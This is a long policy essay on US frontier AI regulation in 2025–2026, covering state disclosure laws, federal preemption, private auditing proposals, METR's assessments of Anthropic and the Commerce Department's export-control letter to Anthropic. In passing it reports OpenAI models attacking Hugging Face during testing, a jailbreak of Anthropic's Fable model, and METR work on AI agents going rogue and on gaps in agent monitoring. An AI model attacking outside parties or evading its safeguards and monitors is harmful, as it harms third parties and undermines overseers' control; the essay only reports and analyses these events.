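The reply is more convincing for some of the duties than for others. The basic notice with each model is close to a product label. Incident reports go to officials in confidence and resemble the accident reports that employers already file with safety agencies. The published frameworks and risk assessments are the most open to legal challenge because they contain judgments as well as facts. A court might uphold them as descriptions of what the company does, or treat them like the reports in *X Corp.* AI developers have less reason to sue than social media companies did, since the major developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them to.

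The developer that did sue, Elon Musk's xAI, challenged a different statute, California's AB 2013. That law requires companies that offer generative AI to post documentation about their training data. xAI argued that it compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling gives SB 53 only limited support. It was preliminary, and a summary of training data is closer to a list of ingredients than an assessment of catastrophic risk is. SB 53 is easier to defend against a trade secrets claim, since it lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why.

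### Cost, thin reports and the next law

The paperwork is light for the companies that now have to do it. A developer that already publishes a system card, a long technical document about a new model, satisfies the law by including the required facts there. Newcomers with less than $500 million in revenue don't need a framework, so Thierer's general complaint that paperwork falls hardest on small firms mostly doesn't apply here.

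A subtler drawback is that the largest companies' habits become the legal minimum. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) connected the request with a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect a company from competitors. Public choice theory predicts that kind of lobbying. But OpenAI's own models had just attacked another company, and according to the same Fortune report, OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI may have wanted both protection from competitors and better security. A legislature can check for the first motive by asking whether a proposed duty would burden a smaller rival more than it would burden OpenAI.

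The penalties are too small to change much by themselves. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is 0.005 percent of that. The law relies on embarrassment and on lawsuits, in which a broken public promise would be useful evidence of negligence. But a company that fears either has a strong reason to promise less. A state could get fuller documents by dictating what a framework must say, but it would then have a much harder time defending the law against a constitutional challenge.

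Many libertarians worry less about the current laws than about what will follow them. They argue that mandatory reports create an office with a staff, and that the staff will find gaps that only more power can fill. There is some evidence for this. About nine months after California's law, Illinois went beyond publication requirements and added compulsory audits. New York's office will be able to consider new duties as soon as the state's law takes effect. Ziosi writes that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and wants California to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

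Lawmakers have also dropped some requirements. As CSIS recounts, California added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, New York did the same with RAISE, and SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down does not appear in later bills. Most of the additions went through a legislature, in public, where opponents could vote against them. New York's rulemaking clause is the exception, and a cautious lawmaker could leave it out without losing anything else in the law. The reports may also contain little that is alarming, which would give sceptics of AI catastrophe official evidence they now lack.

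### One national rule or fifty?

Conservatives have long praised the states as places to try out laws, but many of them want Congress to stop the states from doing this with AI. The disagreement depends partly on whether the three laws in fact form a patchwork. Two law firms analyzed Illinois's statute in the same month and disagreed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". The first firm is closer to the truth on frontier models, because the definitions are nearly identical and a company that reports within 72 hours and registers wherever it must can use one framework everywhere. The thousand bills that Thierer counted concern many other subjects, from chatbots to hiring, and the case for a national rule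 is stronger for those subjects.

The similarity of the laws weakens the argument for state experiment, though. All three states copied the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they all have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed and are effectively running a single experiment. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). No developer can avoid these laws by moving, so the threat of businesses leaving, which usually discourages bad state law, does little here.

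The Constitution does not forbid a state from having this much influence outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the farms were outside California. Opponents of the three AI laws would struggle to win by arguing only that California is governing Texans. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, normally requires an act of Congress.

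In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it. The amendment's sponsor was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

President Trump then tried to act alone. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. Drawing on the compelled-speech argument, it told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws. These two instructions are in tension, because the First Amendment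 limits federal disclosure rules as well as state ones. The Commission's authority over AI developers is also doubtful, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the Commission's interpretation of that authority. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and tied to national security. It would also bar them from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, control where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

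This framework would displace more than disclosure laws. Depending on how Congress worded it, the bar on penalties for third-party misuse could also block some of the lawsuits against OpenAI over shootings. A libertarian who opposes regulators because the courts will deal with harm has reason to read the clause carefully, since it might remove that remedy too.

Other proposals differ on whether to override state laws. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By contrast, Transformer surveyed the three strongest bills and found that none would override stronger state laws. Those bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft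 SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal regulator block dangerous models. Lawyers call a federal rule a floor if states may exceed it and a ceiling if they may not.

| Proposal | What it would displace | What it would leave to the states |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025, dropped) | Most state AI regulation, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like anything else |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Rules on AI development, and penalties on developers for others' misuse | General laws, child protection, data centre siting, states' own use of AI |
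| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Some state laws, with the wording under revision | Unsettled until the company rewrites it |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | No stronger state law | Anything stricter than the federal rule |

OpenAI has described its approach as "reverse federalism", according to Goryachev, a technology blogger. Without a federal safety statute, regulation has to come from the states, and matching state laws can serve as a national standard until Congress writes one. OpenAI cited its own July incident as the reason California should require more, since the attack began in internal testing, before any customer or outside reviewer could have seen the model. The approach would spare companies from conflicting state rules without waiting for Congress. It also means that legislators in three states set policy for the other forty-seven, whose residents did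 not elect them.

A federal ceiling and a federal floor each fit limited-government principles only in part. A ceiling gives companies one rule known in advance, but it moves power to the government furthest from citizens and prevents states from showing that a different rule works better. A floor keeps that freedom but allows the patchwork of state rules to return. Thierer's point about federal expertise supports federal rules for frontier models.

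The moratorium is harder to defend because it would have displaced state rules without putting any federal safety rule in their place. That suits someone who thinks the danger is small, but it is an odd result for someone who thinks the danger calls for national expertise. The moratorium might also violate the anticommandeering doctrine, which conservatives value. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate. A valid preemption law has to regulate private parties or give them rights, as Congress did when it freed airlines to set their own fares. A moratorium could probably pass that test if it explicitly gave developers a federal right to operate free of state rules.

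Congress has a less contentious route, because all three state laws already allow a federal rule to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York let their officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole law, but only if the rule also required independent audits. A short federal reporting statute with a better definition of an incident could therefore end the differences in reporting between California and New York and close the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed, without displacing any state law.

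## Can private auditors replace government inspectors?

Of the three state disclosure laws, only Illinois's requires regular checks by someone outside the company. People who distrust official discretion would mostly prefer that private auditors do these checks rather than government inspectors. Ball has the most detailed plan for private auditing, and several plans now before Congress resemble it.

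### Ball's licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private regulators. Each regulator would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. Developers could voluntarily join one, which would audit them once a year and certify those that met its standards. As long as it met the standards, a participating developer would have a safe harbour, meaning that people hurt by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue it in tort.

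The protection would end if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. It would not cover breaches of consumer protection or civil rights statutes, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Victims of the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test, could therefore still sue. The safe harbour would probably cover the suits over shootings by ChatGPT users unless the plaintiffs could show gross negligence.

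Ball also suggests a weaker version that would give full protection only for smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection might disappear. The weaker version is better policy because lawsuits mainly deter harms that a developer could afford to pay for, and a full safe harbour would remove that deterrent where it works best.

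The idea of competing regulators comes largely from a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Drawing on public choice theory, Ball adds that Americans distrust monopolies yet assume that regulation must have a single supplier. He argues that if several private bodies competed, one that imposed needless rules would lose clients, and another might specialise in models that anyone can download. The commission could license these bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but would have no general power to write rules. The statute would also limit it to dangers such as injury and loss of property, so that an industry threatened by AI could not use the commission to slow the technology down.

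Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball answers that if a body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour at once. Company A would then have reason to avoid a regulator known to go easy on Company B. Ball admits that this is a blunt penalty. If three of the five largest developers used the same body, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day, and officials might hesitate for the same reason they hesitate to let a large bank fail.

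### The June 2026 version

Ball returned to the idea in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, shortly after the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He proposed private auditors as a more predictable alternative.

These auditors would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. They would also examine how it governs recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The first check is easier to pass than the 2025 one, because the developer now writes the standard. But the audits could be more thorough, with AI tools checking continuously instead of people visiting once a year.

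Ball gives several reasons to keep auditing out of government. Auditors need rare technical skills, and agencies cannot match industry pay. Auditors also need a lot of compute quickly, which government purchasing laws make difficult. They have to invent new ways of auditing, which agencies seldom do. Foreign governments, especially in Europe, may also trust a private body more than an agency whose policy changes with each president. Ball would still have officials approve the auditors, and would let national security agencies handle the threats they understand best, such as foreign hackers.

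Pay is the weakest of these reasons, since Congress can exempt an agency from the normal pay scales, and Ball noted in his 2025 paper that the American and British AI safety institutes had hired capable people. Political interference is a stronger reason, because a private auditor would be harder for an administration to shut down. Ball reports that the administration hired an experienced director for CAISI in 2026, dismissed him within days, and reportedly put much of the remaining staff under a stop-work order during the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model.

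Ball is open to several ways of getting developers certified. Governments could require certification, reward it with a safe harbour, or buy only from certified companies. Even without these measures, he thinks few large corporations would use an uncertified developer's models, and insurers might not cover the developer.

An obvious criticism is that developers would write the standards they are audited against. Ball calls this criticism legitimate, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one, and that only experience will improve it. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors would know which practices work, and they or an agency could then write a common standard.

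This is a good reason to let developers write the first draft, but not to let them weaken it later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. An honest auditor could still certify a company that had just made its framework less demanding. California requires developers to publish and explain material changes, which exposes such a retreat but doesn't prevent it.

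### Rival plans

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one independent verification organisation, a private auditor that CAISI licenses. The auditor would continuously assess whether the developer's framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". So it would have to judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality standards, and federal and state attorneys general would enforce the law.

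The draft has no safe harbour and would preserve product liability and other common-law claims. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay experts more than other agencies can. It would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The two representatives later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

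Google wants a single private, independent organisation, with industry backing and federal oversight, to set safety standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed a system without private auditors in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026). CAISI would identify the industry's best practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and name the models that meet them. Those models would receive a safe harbour from state-law liability in that category. CAISI would raise the standard as the best developers improved, so companies would compete on safety.

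The incentive is clever, but a developer could not know in advance whether its next model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals did. Officials would also decide which company gained what Liccardo calls a "decisive regulatory advantage", which is why he wants firewalls against political influence. He bases his case against ordinary regulation on the unreliability of model testing, but testing would presumably also help decide which developers were shielded from lawsuits.

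ARI thinks government has to examine developers first because no private market for these audits exists yet. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out three phases. In the first, government would do all the examinations. In the second, a private verifier chosen by the developer would work alongside it. In the third, two private verifiers would examine each category of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Private firms could judge whether a developer followed its framework, but only officials could judge whether the framework was adequate. Government would keep doing a share of the examinations throughout, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

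| Plan | Who checks the developer? | Against what? | Compulsory? | Legal reward for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | Licensed private bodies | The private body's standards | No | Safe harbour for customers' misuse |
| Ball, June 2026 | Approved private auditors | The developer's own framework | Either way | Possibly a safe harbour or access to government contracts |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Licensed private auditors | Acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk | Yes | None |
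| Google | Independent auditors under one industry-backed body | That body's standards | No | Unspecified in Google's summary |
| Liccardo | CAISI | The industry's best current practice | No | Safe harbour from state-law liability, by category of risk |
| ARI | Government, later with private verifiers | Federal minimum standards and the developer's framework | Yes | None |

Whether a plan is voluntary is a poor guide here to how much officials decide. Liccardo's plan is voluntary, but it gives CAISI more to judge than Ball's plan would give his commission.

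### Polluting plants in Gujarat

The best evidence about whether private auditors tell the truth comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

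Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them had made the numbers up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most.

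The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment method, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. The factories also answered to a regulator that could shut them down, which gave them a reason to care what an honest auditor wrote. And a second engineer can check a smokestack reading, much as a second auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. A second auditor could not check in that way whether the developer's framework is good enough.

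Even so, the Gujarat result is a problem for Ball's proposal. Gujarat's auditors needed state approval, and the rules limited how long they could keep the same client, but neither safeguard kept them honest while the plants chose and paid them. Under Ball's proposal, developers would also choose their regulators, and the main protection against leniency is the threat to revoke a regulator's licence. He also proposes keeping industry veterans off the boards of these private bodies, or making them sell their shares, but those measures address a different conflict of interest.

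ARI's plan does more to address this problem. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and a large disagreement between two examiners would trigger a review. ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one developer, which is hard in such a small industry. In a hypothetical market where five developers each buy one audit a year at the same price, and no auditor may earn more than 25% of its revenue from one client, each auditor would need at least four clients. The cap would protect independence, but it would leave room for only one auditor and so end the competition that Ball wants.

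Assigning auditors by lottery, at a published fee, avoids some of this difficulty. If officials chose each developer's auditor, they could send a hostile one to a company they disliked. A lottery prevents this, and it also stops developers from shopping around. Auditors could no longer compete to please developers, though they could still compete for the licence, for instance by showing that their findings hold up when someone repeats the work. Believers in limited government should find this reform easy to accept, because it takes discretion away from officials and developers alike.

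### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the closest thing the AI industry has to such an auditor. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

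The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse. But a company could use the same veto to hide something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

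Audits can be published with less redaction than this. Earlier in the year, METR also assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has also been willing to contradict the company it reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and said it did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a difference that only someone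 with access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report could have noticed. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR met the Gujarat reforms' condition about money but not the others, because Anthropic picked its auditor and controlled what evidence came out, and no second team repeated the work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some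 of them. Akintola, in Reason, takes the redactions as a sign that Anthropic does not follow its own advice about outside evaluators. METR has found problems at other companies too, and in October it reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early for formal audits of the risk of losing control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should first produce much more evidence. She wants them to publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Those scientists would play some of the role that the returning engineers played in Gujarat. Anthropic's redactions are a large obstacle to this.

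### Evaluators at the next desk

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By October, six METR employees had workspace, equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, though the company could still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company and names two other evaluators working with it, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

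Comparing this arrangement to bank supervision makes it look better than it is. A bank examiner works for the state, has a legal right to see documents, and stays even if the bank dislikes the findings. ARI wants a government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Amodei's November plan would also write embedded evaluators into law, and they could come from government or from government-licensed private organisations.

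Bank supervision is a poor model for limited government, however. Examiners work confidentially, and much of their influence comes from private advice that banks are afraid to ignore. Conservatives have accused them of using it to press banks to drop lawful customers such as payday lenders and cryptocurrency firms. Government examiners can also grow too close to the firms they supervise. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

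A statute could give a private evaluator a bank examiner's right of access without the examiner's informal power. The evaluator could see whatever bears on the developer's safety framework, publish its findings, and appeal to a judge if the developer redacted too much, but could not tell the developer what to do. It would be much more independent than METR is now.

### Cartels and private power

Developers could use certification to keep out competitors. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar tactic in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote an electrical safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic conduit for wiring, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct.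 Established developers could use the same tactic in Google's single industry-backed body to block a start-up's unfamiliar safety method. Ball's competing bodies offer some protection, since a start-up refused by one could try another, but a careless developer could also look for a lenient auditor.

Another objection is that the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving governing power to private parties under the Constitution. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Courts accept private bodies that work under an agency with the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that relied on a private company's forecasts because the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.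 But in 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft looks fairly safe, because attorneys general and courts would impose any penalty. Ball's 2025 plan is more vulnerable. Developers would choose to join, but a private certificate would also end the right to sue for victims of a customer's misuse, who have no such choice. Letting the commission hear appeals about each certificate would probably answer this objection, but it would give officials some of the power that the plan was meant to keep from them. A statute could limit that power by allowing the commission to review only whether the private body had applied its published standards.

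Some libertarians also doubt that certification would stay voluntary. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman preferred certification to licensing because it lets people without a certificate keep working and lets customers decide whether to hire them. Banks that refuse to buy uncertified models are exercising that freedom, even if the developer feels it has no choice. A safe harbour is different, because the state creates the advantage and injured strangers bear the losses. Procurement rules also use the government's buying power to favour certified models. The White House is already leaning towards government backing for private audits, with a voluntary accord that gives six companies until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors.

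Courts could unintentionally add to the pressure to get certified, because judges treat a company's failure to meet industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. If a developer declined certification, plaintiffs might cite the refusal in every lawsuit against it. A legislature that wanted the scheme to stay voluntary could say in the statute that lacking a certificate is not evidence of negligence. The developer would then have to defend its actual precautions, as it does now.

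## Does the absence of a licensing law keep the state out?

None of the audit plans before Congress has become law, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But during the year federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, approved the first customers for an OpenAI model, and told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. They mostly used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, and in OpenAI's case they simply asked.

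### Testing by agreement

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models that developers agree to share. Under agreements with NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the results public or cover every frontier developer. The agreements also gave CAISI no power to hold a model back, so this kind of testing leaves officials very little to decide.

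Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added the voluntary review of unreleased models and put security agencies in charge of it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get such a model before the public does.

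The order's promise that this would not become a licensing system was narrow, providing only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws and gives nobody a right to sue over a breach. An official who wanted a licence requirement therefore only needed to find authority for one in a different statute. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would work as compulsory preapproval, as he recalls in Hyperdimensional. Ten days later the Commerce Department found authority for a licence requirement in another statute.

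### The June letter

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier, or Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

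Officials had acted after a partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because Commerce published neither the letter nor its evidence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later.

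On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 family at about the same time and, at the government's request, limited access to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list is secret and that nobody can apply to join it. No public order required OpenAI to do this, and the company complied while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

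Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. CAISI tested Anthropic's new safety filter. Most of this is sensible, and Anthropic might have done some of it anyway. But a duty to coordinate launches comes close to preclearance, and it binds one company because of a private negotiation held under a licence requirement that has since been lifted.

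Ball points out that a developer recoups much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that window lasts three months, Anthropic lost about a fifth of it in the nineteen days without the model.

### How an "is-informed" letter works

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Normally its Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items, and any exporter can look up whether it needs a licence. With an "is-informed" letter, the bureau instead tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually needs.

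According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules often follow. Secrecy makes some sense in those cases, since a public warning would give the buyer time to stock up. It made less sense for Fable, because millions of people could see that it had disappeared.

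Commerce cited two powers as legal grounds. It can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A foreign spy agency would want a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them, and Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had a basis in the public record.

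Rozenshtein thinks the law most easily supports controls on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. He also sees an arguable case for controlling some of a model's answers, because the export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.

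The letter went much further than that. Fable's customers never receive its weights. They send a prompt and get back a reply, and Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export of the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, its own bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to listed countries, but the letter covered people from other countries, such as Canada, who had no ties to military intelligence.

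Commerce's best reply is that a foreign rival could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing the weights, by training its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because distilling a model may be far easier than reconstructing source code.

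Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, and no court settled the matter. Companies also have fewer ways to challenge export decisions than most other agency decisions, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

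### The letter under the six questions

The six questions used earlier to compare safety measures show how far the June letter departed from the voluntary system Trump had set up ten days before.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | June letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after harm? | Before release | After release, before any reported harm |
| Who decides? | The NSA director on which models count, the developer on whether to take part | Commerce Secretary |
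| Standard | Classified test of hacking skill | Unacceptable risk, with no published test |
| Burden of proof | None, since the developer may decline | Anthropic |
| Deadlines and review | Up to 30 days of access, no right to sue | Immediate effect, narrow grounds for court review |
| What the state learns | The model, if the developer shares it | Launch plans, reports of misuse and the results of filter tests, under the terms of Fable's return |

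The letter gave officials more discretion than the simple licensing law in that comparison would. An agency enforcing such a law would have to apply one statute to every developer, whereas Commerce chose a single company and settled the terms with it in private. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Export officials normally have up to 90 days to resolve a licence application, which could take up most of the period when a new model makes money.

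Commerce could have acted more openly without any new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and use its category for new technologies to publish a control on every model that has them. OpenAI and Google would then have learned of the government's concerns when Anthropic did, and could have designed their next models accordingly. Hayek's preference for general rules applies whether or not Congress has passed a licensing statute. Officials with broad old powers can publish a rule, but they don't have to.

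### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the June letter arrived, which makes the motive for the letter harder to judge. The Defense Department had been using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by 27 February, and Anthropic refused. That day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

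Judge Rita Lin struck down these measures on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and broken the procurement statute it relied on. Much of her evidence came from the government's own conduct. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, a step that would have treated it as essential to national security.

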